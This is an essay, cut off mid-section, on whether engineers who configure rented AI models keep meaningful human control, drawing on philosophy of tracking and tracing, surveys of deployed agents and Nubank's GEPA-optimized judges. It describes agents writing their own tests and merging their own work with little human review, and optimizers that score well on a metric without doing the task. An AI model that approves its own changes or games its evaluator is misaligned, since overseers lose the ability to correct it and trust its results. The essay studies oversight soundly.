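# Do Human Engineers Who Configure AI Models Keep Meaningful Control Over Them?

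## The claim, and what would count as human control

Most organizations that use AI rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They configure it by writing instructions, connecting it to their own records and software, testing the result, and deciding when customers or staff may use it. This can change how the model behaves without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what it outputs for a given input. Software engineers usually do this work. Whether they control what they configure depends partly on how the work goes and partly on what control is. Philosophers who study autonomous weapons and self-driving cars have thought hardest about what control is. They use the term *meaningful human control* for control under which a system responds to the relevant human reasons and someone understands it well enough to answer for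 it.

A model is *frozen* if its weights do not change while it is in use. A frozen model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless other software stores the information and feeds it back in. The *configuration* is everything around the model that an organization can change: instructions, tools, memory, workflow, permissions, and the choice of model. A model's *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions it receives before any user's message. Some models work as agents, taking actions over many steps as well as answering questions. The *harness* is the part of the configuration that runs a model as an agent: its instructions, tools, memory, checks, and control code.

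Usage of the term "harness" varies. Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), defines the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as "the collection of instructions and tools", and treats an agent as a model plus a harness. The two parts are not wholly independent. Willison reads Chua as the first OpenAI insider to acknowledge that the company trained its Codex models for the Codex harness, so OpenAI had one configuration in mind when it set the models' weights.

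### One change to a returns assistant

An online shoe shop, for example, might use a frozen model in a chat window to handle returns. The system prompt contains the shop's policy, which allows refunds within 30 days. The model has tools for looking up orders and issuing return labels, and permission to refund up to $150 without asking anyone.

On day 34, a customer writes in about boots whose sole split on the first wet walk. The assistant cites the 30-day rule and refuses. A support worker reading old conversations notices the refusal and thinks it was wrong. The shop meant the limit to apply to people who change their minds, but nobody had written that down.

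An engineer then proposes a change. The simplest is to add a sentence to the system prompt saying that the limit does not apply to faulty goods. The engineer could also remove the assistant's permission to refuse such requests and route them to staff instead. The proposal can also come from a *prompt optimizer*, which is software that writes new prompts, scores them on examples and keeps the best.

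The engineer next runs the old and new prompts on 200 stored conversations, and an *evaluator* turns each reply into a score or a pass or fail. The evaluator may be a fixed test, such as whether the assistant issued a label, a person who reads the replies, or a second language model that grades them against a written rubric (an *LLM judge*). The shop also needs a *criterion*, the measure by which it prefers one configuration to another. Different criteria can favor different prompts even when the replies are the same. Suppose 20 of the 200 conversations concern faulty shoes. If the criterion is the share of customers who get what the policy intends, the new prompt wins. If it is the average cost of refunds, the old prompt wins, because a refusal costs nothing.

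A person or an automated system must now accept the change. Many firms use an *approval gate*, a rule that a change cannot take effect until a reviewer has approved it and it has passed required checks. The shop then releases the new prompt, perhaps starting with an *A/B test* in which a random tenth of customers get the new version, the rest keep the old one, and the shop compares results after two weeks. Afterwards it watches complaints and refund totals, and can restore the old prompt if they look bad. Any fault that turns up starts the next round of changes.

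People can do every job in this cycle. So, increasingly, can software.

### The optimistic argument

Those who think that people remain in charge of this process can argue as follows:

1. A frozen model does not adapt itself.
2. Adapting it to a particular use takes judgment about goals, context and failures.
3. People supply that judgment.
4. Therefore people direct the adaptation.

None of the writers who defend these steps sets out all four. The full argument combines what engineers say about their own work with scholars' forecasts of how work will change.

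It is almost true by definition that a frozen model does not adapt itself, but practice gives the claim some content. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI spent five months building a software product in which Codex wrote every line. When Codex failed at a task, "the fix was almost never 'try harder.'" The engineers asked which capability was missing and added it to Codex's environment, so the improvement came through the configuration.

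The premise has a weakness, though. Much of a configuration is text, which language models can write. Lopopolo reports that the team made its repairs "always by having Codex itself write the fix", so the model was rewriting the setup it worked in even though its weights didn't change.

The need for judgment has better support. Lopopolo says Codex made slow progress at first because the engineers had not specified its environment fully enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that anyone who has outsourced software knows that "unambiguously specifying what is desired" takes a surprisingly large share of the effort. An article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, describes harnesses as an attempt to write down what experienced developers know, but says they "can only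 go so far". It recommends directing human input to where it matters most, not necessarily trying to eliminate it. In the case of the split boots, a capable model might guess that the 30-day limit was for changes of mind, but someone would still have to decide whether the guess was right for this shop.

Lopopolo says that engineers supply the judgment, "We prioritize work, translate user feedback into acceptance criteria, and validate outcomes," and sums up the arrangement as "Humans steer. Agents execute." Narayanan and Kapoor expect human labor in general to move toward specification and oversight, and they give a reason to think this arrangement will last. They argue that firms will be constantly tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end, but that doing so makes the work harder to understand and control, and that those risks "will act as a natural check against ceding too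 much control". They expect this check to come mainly from market forces, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, with regulation as a backup. Others expect competition to leave firms no choice but to cede control.

The argument's third step doesn't fully support its conclusion. A person can contribute a great deal to a process without determining where it goes. For example, the shop could ask a support clerk to mark what the customer deserved in each of the 200 conversations. The clerk would exercise judgment 200 times, but the marks would change nothing if a manager had already settled on refund cost as the criterion.

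Lopopolo's team shows how widely the two can differ. Its engineers may review the code changes that Codex proposes, but they do not have to. Other agents do almost all of the reviewing, and Codex often merges its own work into the product. Codex also wrote the tests, the release tooling and the evaluation harnesses. It escalates to a human "only when judgment is required", and on that description the agent decides when that is. The team merged about 1,500 changes, roughly a million lines in total, at 3.5 changes per engineer per day. That is some 2,300 lines per engineer per day, more than anybody reads closely alongside other duties.

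But the same engineers decided what the product was for and which structural rules its code had to obey. They once spent every Friday cleaning up poor code by hand, and later turned their preferences into written principles that background agents now enforce. They may well direct the work at the level of goals while knowing little about most of its details. Still, Lopopolo works for the company that makes Codex, describes a product with a few hundred internal users and some outside testers, and warns readers not to assume that the results carry over to other settings. The account makes "humans steer" believable for one team, but deciding whether it is true even there requires a standard for what counts as steering.

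### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in the dispute over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) credits the campaign group Article 36 with introducing it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and finds that it still has no universally accepted definition. Later philosophers mostly build on the account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018).

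They begin by rejecting the idea that having a human "in the loop" is enough. A person may be present, and even have some causal influence, but be unable to affect the parts of the process that matter most morally. Or the person may have too little information and too few options, like an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

They replace it with an account adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. Someone with agoraphobia may recognize that a stranger in the street needs help, but the phobia keeps them from acting on that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from a single mind to arrangements of people and machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions.

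*Tracking* requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. This is a counterfactual condition, modelled on the one in Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If the relevant reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently. The system must also track the relevant facts, since a weapon cannot carry out a commander's wish to spare children if it fails to detect them. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but stays still when only the humidity changes.

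Good results do not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new photographs without error. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. An evaluator can have the same defect. If an LLM judge gives high marks to an apologetic tone, the shop's scores may rise for months while customers with split boots keep getting polite refusals.

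*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The condition is demanding because one person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the condition. The same could happen in the shop if the engineer knows that the assistant cannot tell a manufacturing fault from ordinary wear but regards refunds as the manager's business, while the manager answers for refunds but believes that the assistant can tell the difference.

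Satisfying both conditions does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The attack is unlawful but still under meaningful human control. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) prefer to treat the conditions as criteria that a system meets to a greater or lesser extent, which suits firms better than a yes-or-no verdict.

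The theory needs one adjustment before it applies to configuration. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had in mind systems that act in the world, such as a weapon or a car, and adaptation happens one level above such systems. The returns assistant may follow the shop's current policy exactly, while the process that keeps rewriting the policy responds only to refund totals. In that case, the assistant tracks a prompt that does not itself track anyone's view of what customers are owed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow any number of levels, models and devices between a person and the final effect, so it is fair to apply their conditions to the whole adaptation process, including its engineers, optimizers, evaluators and release rules.

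Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make the most careful case that work done in advance can count as control. An agent that takes dozens of actions an hour is useless if someone must approve each one, and reviewing the totals afterwards comes too late to prevent harm. Control therefore has to come largely from what they call the normative agenda, in which a person sets out beforehand the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back. The person then reads the record of what the agent did, revises the agenda, and runs the agent again.

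Their running example is an agent that manages the correspondence of the head of a research group. Over a week it declines a number of meetings, each for a sound local reason. The refusals fall mostly on students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would reject that pattern, but someone who approved the decisions one at a time could miss it, because no single refusal reveals it. Someone who had configured the agent by writing a commitment to mentoring into the agenda, and then checked a week's decisions against it, would have a decent chance of catching the pattern.

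However, the defense holds only if the agent's behavior changes when the agenda changes and someone reads the record. An agenda that nobody inspects can become what Baum and colleagues call oversight theatre, where the documents of control exist but have no effect. They also concede that an employer or a regulator may restrict what a person can write into the agenda. This concession matters greatly for employed engineers, because it leaves open whether the reasons in the configuration are their own.

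Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to be effective and proportionate to a system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," The National Law Review, July 2026).

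### Whose reasons, and which kind

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven decline to specify whose reasons these are, and their definition requires only that they belong to human beings. A system may therefore ignore its operator and still be under human control, if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of its designers or of legislators.

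Mecacci and Santoni de Sio extend the range of possible controllers further, to companies, societies and states. They place reasons on a scale by their distance from the system's behavior. *Proximal* reasons are close to it, such as a driver's intention to brake now. *Distal* reasons are further away and more general, such as the plan to get home safely or a whole society's traffic norms. A system can respond to proximal reasons without responding to distal ones. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car was built to obey its driver's commands and would have stopped if the driver had braked. But it couldn't detect that the driver was not going to brake, or slow down by itself to serve the driver's broader aim of arriving alive.

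In the shop example, suppose the engineer wants customers with faulty boots to get their money back, the firm wants to keep refund costs down, and the public, through consumer law, expects sellers to put faulty goods right. If the prompts change in response to refund costs, the adaptation tracks the firm's reasons but not the engineer's or the public's, which raises the question of whether anyone has lost control.

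One can argue that humans have not lost control when an engineer merely implements the firm's criterion. The firm owns the assistant and pays for its mistakes, and employees in every trade carry out decisions they did not make, as a bricklayer does when following an architect's drawings.

But tracing makes this answer harder to defend, because a firm can have a target without any individual in it who both understands what the target does to the assistant and expects to answer for it. Targets also outlast the people who had reasons for them, so a cost metric set three managers ago may have no one who can explain it. Baum and colleagues exclude deployments controlled by an institution from the scope of their theory, so the philosophy is least developed in the setting where most configuration takes place.

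For Liu and Xu, human agency means that people set a system's central goals on the basis of social ethics and the common good, keep final authority over the crucial choices, and actually shape the outcome through those choices. That standard is demanding for a shoe shop, but less so for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue on grounds of fairness that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. It would therefore be unfair to blame an engineer for a change they had no authority to refuse.

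Another dispute is about what kind of reason counts. A *motivating* reason is whatever moves a person to act. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favor of acting, whether or not anyone notices it. Veluwenkamp (2022) illustrates the difference with a woman who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

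Veluwenkamp observes that much of the literature on meaningful human control is written as if systems should track intentions and plans, which are motivating reasons. The argument against this is that the theory gets its appeal from accounts of individual responsibility, and those accounts hold that an addict with an irresistible craving is not in control. Yet the addict's behavior closely follows motivating reasons, because the addict wants the drug, has a belief about how to get it, and acts on both. The addict fails to respond to the good reasons to stop. So if control means the same thing for a system as for a person, tracking motivating reasons is not enough, and the system must track normative reasons.

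A team configuring a model under pressure to hit a quarterly number has a powerful motivating reason to ship whatever raises it. An adaptation process that closely follows that number tracks the team's motives very well, but on Veluwenkamp's view it may be no more under control than the addict is.

Veluwenkamp acknowledges a problem with his position. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person is a good reason for everybody. If so, a system that tracks good reasons doesn't track any particular person's reasons, and tracking can no longer help to establish who is responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses: deny that reasons are shared, settle for motivating reasons and give up the support from theories of responsibility, or leave the question of who is responsible entirely to tracing. He thinks the last is the most plausible. Baum and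 colleagues reply that reasons enter a configuration through the roles people hold, so a supervisor's duty to students belongs to that supervisor even if its ultimate justification would motivate anyone.

The dispute also bears on the case of the unlawful commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon passes because it tracks the commander's reasons, bad as they are. If only normative reasons count, it is hard to see how the weapon could pass, since the facts about the people in its path counted against the attack. Philosophers have not settled this, and an inquiry into how companies configure chatbots will not settle it either. The inquiry can use a more modest test that both sides could accept as a starting point.

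### Directing and executing

An engineer *directs* an adaptation if different reasons on the engineer's part would have led to a different deployed configuration, and otherwise *executes* it. This is a working test for the cases that follow, and none of the sources above proposes it. It borrows the counterfactual form of tracking and applies it to one person at a time.

Suppose the engineer who added a sentence about faulty goods had instead concluded that staff should handle every such complaint. If the shop would then have deployed a prompt that sends those customers to staff, the engineer directed the change. If the shop deploys whichever prompt costs least in an A/B test, regardless of what the engineer thinks about boots or customers, the engineer executed the change. The work may have taken great skill in both cases.

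Agreement with a metric is therefore not evidence of control by itself, because an engineer who is happy with what the metric selects does the same things, day to day, as an engineer whose opinion decides the matter. Their behavior differs only when opinion and metric conflict, so the cases to look for are those in which someone refused a change that scored well, someone released a change that scored badly, or a team replaced a criterion after an objection. Approvals of high-scoring changes are much weaker evidence, however many there are. The power to resign is also little evidence of control if a successor would ship the same prompt.

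An engineer who chose the criterion in March may still direct the prompts that an optimizer writes in June, provided that a different view in March would have led them to choose a different criterion. Drunk drivers are a familiar parallel in the literature on responsibility. They are in no state to decide anything when they crash, but they answer for the earlier decision to drink. The link between the engineer's choice and the prompts weakens as the shop sells new products and gets new kinds of complaint that the engineer never considered, unless the engineer keeps checking the output and can still change the criterion.

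Some cases are awkward for the test, such as one where a manager would overrule the engineer on any disagreement but never does because none arises. Under the test, this engineer only executes, since the shop would have deployed the same configuration even if the engineer's reasons had been different. Fischer and Ravizza look at the process that actually produced the decision, and they could hold the engineer fully responsible. The test measures only influence over the configuration, so blame has to be argued separately. It also allows for degrees, because an engineer may be free to choose the wording of a refusal but have no say in whether the shop refuses.

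Even if the engineers only carry out changes, humans may still be in control. A product manager or founder may be directing the engineers, in which case control has moved up the hierarchy. The alarming finding would be that nobody's reasons affect which changes are made, or that the only person whose reasons do doesn't understand what the changes will do.

The test is less demanding than Veluwenkamp's standard because it doesn't require the engineer's reasons to be good. One can therefore apply it without first settling what the shop owes its customers. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because if no change in an engineer's reasons would have altered the configuration, good reasons would not have altered it either. Passing leaves open whether the reasons were good and whether anyone can answer for the outcome. Settling those points requires looking at how the parts of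 the cycle are divided among people and programs, and the same five questions show this division in every case.

1. Who proposes the change? It may be a person, a prompt optimizer or the model itself. Whoever proposes also fixes the range from which others choose, and a reviewer who sees only the three best-scoring prompts cannot pick a fourth.
2. Who sets the criterion? In the shop this decided the fate of the split boots before anyone had compared two prompts. A criterion can also arrive from outside, as a benchmark that the whole industry uses or as a sales target.
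3. Who accepts the change? A named reviewer may do it, or an approval gate that opens when a score passes a threshold. If it is a reviewer, it matters what the reviewer saw and how much time there was to look.
4. Who can refuse or reverse the change, and at what cost? Restoring an old prompt may take a minute. It may also mean missing a target, annoying users who liked the new version, or defying a superior, and a power that costs too much to use is one that people seldom use.
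5. Who understands the change well enough to answer for it? This is the tracing condition put to a single change. It calls for an individual who knows what the new configuration makes the model do, and who expects the customer with the split boots to come asking.

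## Agents that engineers still configure by hand

In 2025, most teams using AI agents wrote the instructions largely themselves, let the agents take only a few steps at a time, and had people check the results. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, found this pattern in both interviews and a survey. It is the best evidence for the optimistic argument that engineers keep meaningful control.

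The researchers, most of them at UC Berkeley, collected their data from April to November 2025. They interviewed the engineers behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in pilots, all with real users. Their 47-question online survey drew 306 valid responses, and their main results use the 86 that concerned agents in production or in pilots. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies a good deal between findings.

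### What the teams did

Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used off-the-shelf models without changing the weights. Five fine-tuned a model for at least some of their work, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the teams therefore used the kind of frozen model that the optimistic argument describes.

Of the 53 survey respondents who said how they made their prompts, 34% wrote them by hand and 45% drafted them by hand with a language model's help. Only five (9%) used a prompt optimizer. Of the 20 interviewed teams, only one had explored automated optimization. The bank Nubank uses both hand-written prompts and an optimizer for its customer-support agents.

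Pan and colleagues add the first two groups together and conclude that humans dominate prompt construction, at 79%. But "with a model's help" could mean that an engineer asked a model to tidy the grammar, or that the engineer asked for a complete prompt, skimmed it and pasted it in. In the second case, the engineer only accepted what the model proposed.

The agents had little freedom. Among 60 respondents, 68% said their agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had laid out the workflow in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It does each task by itself, but engineers fixed the order. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, inside a sandbox, a closed environment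 where mistakes do no damage.

Among 31 respondents, 74% relied on people to check outputs, whether domain experts, operators or end users, and 52% used an LLM judge. Respondents could pick more than one method. Every interviewed team with an LLM judge also used human review. Typically, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and the team sent an expert the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system.

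These findings give fairly good evidence that people propose most changes, sometimes with a model drafting them. They give less evidence about who controls the measurement. An engineer who approves an agent's plan for fixing a server outage decides what happens to that server, but may have no more say in whether the agent's prompt changes next week than the shoe shop's clerk had in choosing the criterion.

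Teams without a benchmark may rely on A/B tests rather than a person's judgment. Customers' behavior produces the result of an A/B test, and that result determines which configuration the company uses unless someone there is free to overrule it. Some of the 15 teams may have treated such results as advisory and others as binding. The percentages don't show who could release or withdraw a new configuration.

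Writing a prompt by hand also may not guarantee understanding it. About half of 33 respondents kept their system prompts under 500 tokens, which is a few hundred words. But 12% had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, and the interviews suggest that prompts this long build up over time as teams add guardrails, exceptions and policies. People may have written every line of such a prompt without anyone knowing how the whole prompt affects the model's behavior. When 29 respondents ranked their difficulties, 38% put technical performance first. Only one respondent (3%) put first the transparency and governance category, which includes who is liable for an agent's decisions. Pan and colleagues point out that a low rank means lower priority, not that teams had solved the problem or thought it unimportant.

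### Why they did it, and which reasons would last

The teams told Pan and colleagues that they preferred methods that they could control and interpret and that let them iterate quickly. The researchers also speculate that optimizers may create extra engineering work.

Teams also worried about changing models. Prompts, evaluations and the software that runs an agent become fitted to one model's behavior, so switching to a newer, more capable model can break a working agent. One team kept an old model running alongside its replacement for this reason. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because the team has to repeat the training when the version changes.

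Finally, few tasks come with a quick automatic check. Engineers can check a coding agent's work by compiling the code and running tests, but the insurance agent's mistakes show up much later, as a financial loss or a patient left waiting for approval.

Better evaluators and optimizers would probably remove speed as a reason to configure agents by hand. Working by hand is fast when there is no reliable score to optimize, but when there is one, software can try hundreds of prompts overnight.

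The problems with new models are a good reason to prefer prompts to fine-tuning, but not to prefer people to optimizers. If an upgrade breaks a prompt, running an optimizer again may well cost less than paying an engineer to repair the wording by trial and error. However, the evaluation may also be fitted to the old model, so someone has to check it before trusting its scores.

The shortage of automatic checks is likely to ease, partly because of the reviewers' own work. Interviewed teams in fields as different as human resources and data analysis described the same routine. They start with a set of questions and correct answers, collect real interactions with users, and have experts review these to enlarge the set. The experts' verdicts are saved, so an optimizer could later use them without the experts. After a year, the shoe shop might have thousands of conversations labeled with what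 the customer deserved, and it would need the clerk much less. The shortage would last longer for some tasks. A judge can guess how an insurer will respond to a claim, but the team still has to wait for the response to know whether the guess was right.

Of the reasons to configure agents by hand, interpretability has the best chance of lasting. If a patient asks why an agent left something out of a claim, a high score doesn't explain the omission, so someone has to know what the configuration tells the model to do. Anyone can read an optimizer's prompt, even if they can't tell why a certain phrase raises the score, and better optimizers might produce clearer prompts. The need for interpretability supports keeping a person who understands and accepts changes. It is a much weaker reason to have a person write them, since a model can already write changes to its own configuration in the Self-Harness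 system.

Pan and colleagues are more hopeful. They think human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle, and they warn against seeing it only as a temporary constraint. They have some evidence for this view, since teams knowingly gave up capability to get agents they could control. Research prototypes also ran for more steps than deployed agents did, which Pan and colleagues take as a sign that teams limit autonomy as they move toward deployment. This is close to the market check that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

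However, the check depends on agents being unreliable. Pan and colleagues say that human involvement currently makes up for weak evaluation and supplies knowledge of the field. A company can try to replace both, and it has a motive to do so. Of the 66 respondents who gave their reasons for building agents, 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spend on tasks, and reviewing agents' work also takes paid hours. The study is good evidence that firms chose human involvement in 2025, but weak evidence that they would keep choosing it once they trusted their evaluators.

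### When engineers can't act on what they find

Human judgment can also fail to steer a model when people still do the work themselves. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, including software engineers, designers, data scientists, researchers and marketers. Most built products on models they did not train. Their evaluation practices ranged from "vibe checks", which meant reading a few outputs and judging them by feel, to work on how their organization handles evaluation.

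The gap in the title is between collecting results and doing something useful with them. Practitioners could see that a product was failing but could not isolate the cause, which might lie in the prompt, in the retrieval software that fetches documents for the model, or in the model itself. Suppose the shoe shop's assistant keeps refusing refunds for split boots after the engineer has rewritten the prompt. The new sentence may be unclear, the retrieval software may be supplying last year's policy, or the model may read "the sole split" as a description of ordinary wear. Each problem needs a different repair, and the engineer can't tell from a falling satisfaction score which one to make. Earlier research on machine-learning systems, which van der Maden and colleagues cite, found that the parts interact so closely that improving one can make another worse.

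An engineer in this position still directs the adaptation but cannot rely on the prompt to control the assistant's behavior. The engineer's reasons shape the configuration but may not affect what the assistant does, so the assistant does not track them. The tracing condition is also hard to meet, because nobody can say what the change will do.

The harder a failure is to explain, the more tempting it is for engineers to use an optimizer instead of looking for the cause. They need a diagnosis to make a sensible repair themselves, but an optimizer can work from a score alone and raise it without anyone finding out what was wrong.

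van der Maden and colleagues do not regard vibe checks as a stopgap until better metrics arrive. They consider them a necessary response to models whose output varies, and propose changes in how teams work together to make such judgments more systematic. One of their examples is the Google team behind NotebookLM, a product that turns documents into AI-generated podcasts. The team wanted to know whether the podcasts were entertaining, and found that neither yes-or-no ratings nor rating scales captured it. This supports the optimists, because if nobody can score a quality, no optimizer can aim for it. But a company can always optimize something nearby that it can score, such as how long people listen, and may then stop asking whether anyone was entertained.

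Teams at large companies also relied on manual work. A study by Nahar and colleagues, cited by van der Maden and colleagues, looked at teams at Microsoft that were building language models into products. Those teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. They may have tested so much by hand because they trusted human judgment, but it may equally have been because they had nothing better.

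### How far the evidence reaches

Pan and colleagues first interviewed teams at large technology companies in their own professional network, then worked outward from there. They publicized the survey through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and company policy determined which of them could talk. All the information they gave about their agents was self-reported, so an engineer asked how a team checks its agent may have described the official procedure rather than what the team does when it is busy. The researchers say they are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which would help reduce this reliance on self-reporting.

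Several of the percentages come from small numbers of respondents. The 74% who relied on human evaluation are 23 people out of 31. Even if those 31 had been a random sample, which they were not, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 57% and 86%. The interviews and the survey also seem to have reached rather different groups. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had built their own software for running agents, while 61% of survey respondents on that question used a framework made by someone else. Combining the two sets of figures to describe the whole industry would therefore be unwise, and Pan and colleagues offer their findings as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The main analysis also covers only agents that reached users, so it can't establish that human involvement got them there.

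The period the study covers also ended a year ago. Half of the interviewed teams said they used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, whose developers have since released much more capable models. Some teams had limited their agents' steps because the agents planned unpredictably. That reason weakens as models improve, but someone still has to answer for the result.

At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also reports that humans remain involved as parts of AI research become automated, and that the research as a whole has not sped up significantly from end to end.

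The figure fits the optimistic argument, but "steer or contribute" covers both an engineer who decided what a change was for and one who fixed a failing test in a change that somebody else had ordered. That difference matters to the argument, and the figure doesn't show it. DeepMind also trains its own models, so its code changes include much work that a company renting a model never does. And code is the easiest kind of work for software to check, so it is a poor guide to how long people will stay involved in handling insurance claims or customer complaints.

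*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported on November 29 that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This is compatible with the 88% figure, which counts the changes that a person had some part in but doesn't measure how large that part was. The figure could stay at 88% for years while each person's share of the work and the decisions kept shrinking.

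## Nubank's customer-support agents

Nubank is a digital bank with more than 100 million customers in Brazil, Mexico and Colombia. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five of the bank's support agents. Staff revise the agents' prompts, and an optimizer called GEPA revises the prompts of the LLM judges that score the agents. The judges' scores help determine which agent prompts reach customers, so changing a judge can change the agents without anyone editing the agents' prompts. Everyone who wrote the paper worked at Nubank, and the results are the bank's own.

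### From a missed apartment number to a new prompt

The card-delivery agent answers customers who ask where their card is. It looks up the customer's profile and the delivery record, asks about the address, and offers to send another card if it can't resolve the problem. Its prompt has several parts, including general instructions, reply templates, descriptions of the tools, and "routines", which turn the bank's written procedures for human staff into ordered steps. Each part has its own version number, so someone can replace a single step of a routine.

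Suppose a customer who has moved needs a replacement card, and the agent asks for "your full address" but not for an apartment number. The card may never arrive. An LLM judge reads the conversation and fails it, because its rubric requires the agent to request the street, number, city, state, postal code and at least one further detail. The team traces the failure to a step in the routine, and a domain expert rewrites that step. The judges then score the new version on real or simulated conversations. If it does worse than the current version, the team drops it. Otherwise, the team releases it to 1% of customer traffic and increases the share if the results look good.

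Ten variants of the agent reached customers this way. The bank compared their transactional net promoter scores and self-service rates. The transactional net promoter score measures satisfaction through a survey right after the conversation. It is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, so it can range from −100 to 100. The self-service rate is the share of cases that customers complete without a human agent.

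People had real influence here. When the team replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the agent began to answer without first looking up the customer's records, which GPT-4.1 had done unasked. The team found the cause and added one instruction telling the agent to call its tools before replying. The GPT-5 variant then failed less often on every judge except the one for conciseness, and it did better with customers. Many of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed could not trace a bad result to its cause in this way. Having separate prompt parts and a log of every tool call probably helped Nubank's team do so. Gupta and colleagues also claim that changing one routine step doesn't require re-testing the whole prompt. That is harder to accept, since the parts of a prompt can affect one another.

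### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves a prompt by having a language model read about its failures. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the goal as finding the prompt π with the highest expected score:

π* = argmax over π of E[ μ(Φ(x; π), m) ]

Here x is an input, Φ(x; π) is what the system outputs when it uses prompt π, m is whatever the evaluator knows about the right answer, and μ is a metric that gives the output a score from 0 to 1. The model's weights stay fixed. GEPA has a limited budget of runs and spends it as follows:

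1. It divides the training examples into a learning set and a comparison set, and scores the starting prompt on the comparison set.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few learning examples. It records the model's reasoning and output, the score, and any written feedback, such as an error message or a person's explanation.
3. A second model reads this record, works out in words what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt.
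4. GEPA runs the revision on the same few examples. If the average score rises, the revision joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole comparison set. Otherwise GEPA discards it.
5. It returns to step 2 until the budget runs out, then outputs the prompt with the best average on the comparison set.

The "Pareto" part is how GEPA picks a prompt in step 2. For each comparison example, GEPA records which prompts scored highest. It keeps the prompts that are best on at least one example, removes any that another prompt dominates, and draws one at random, favoring those that lead on more examples. A judge prompt with a poor average may be the only one that handles customers who are keeping their old address. GEPA can keep revising it and may produce a prompt that handles the other customers too. A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score tends to get stuck. In a test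 on four tasks with a small open model, that strategy raised the average score by 6.05 points, compared with 12.44 for GEPA's.

Agrawal and colleagues also rewarded GEPA for finding prompts that lowered a model's accuracy on competition mathematics while still describing the task correctly. One such prompt included trivia about honey and the Nile, and the model's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. GEPA optimizes for whatever metric it is given, even a bad one, and optimizers in other systems have found ways to score well without doing the task. Control over GEPA therefore depends heavily on control over the metric.

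### How three analysts shaped the judges

At Nubank, the judges were scored on their agreement with people. Three operations analysts who knew the business marked conversations as pass or fail on five questions, such as whether the agent had collected a usable address. The majority decided each label. The analysts also wrote down their reasons, which GEPA gave to the model that revised the judges' prompts.

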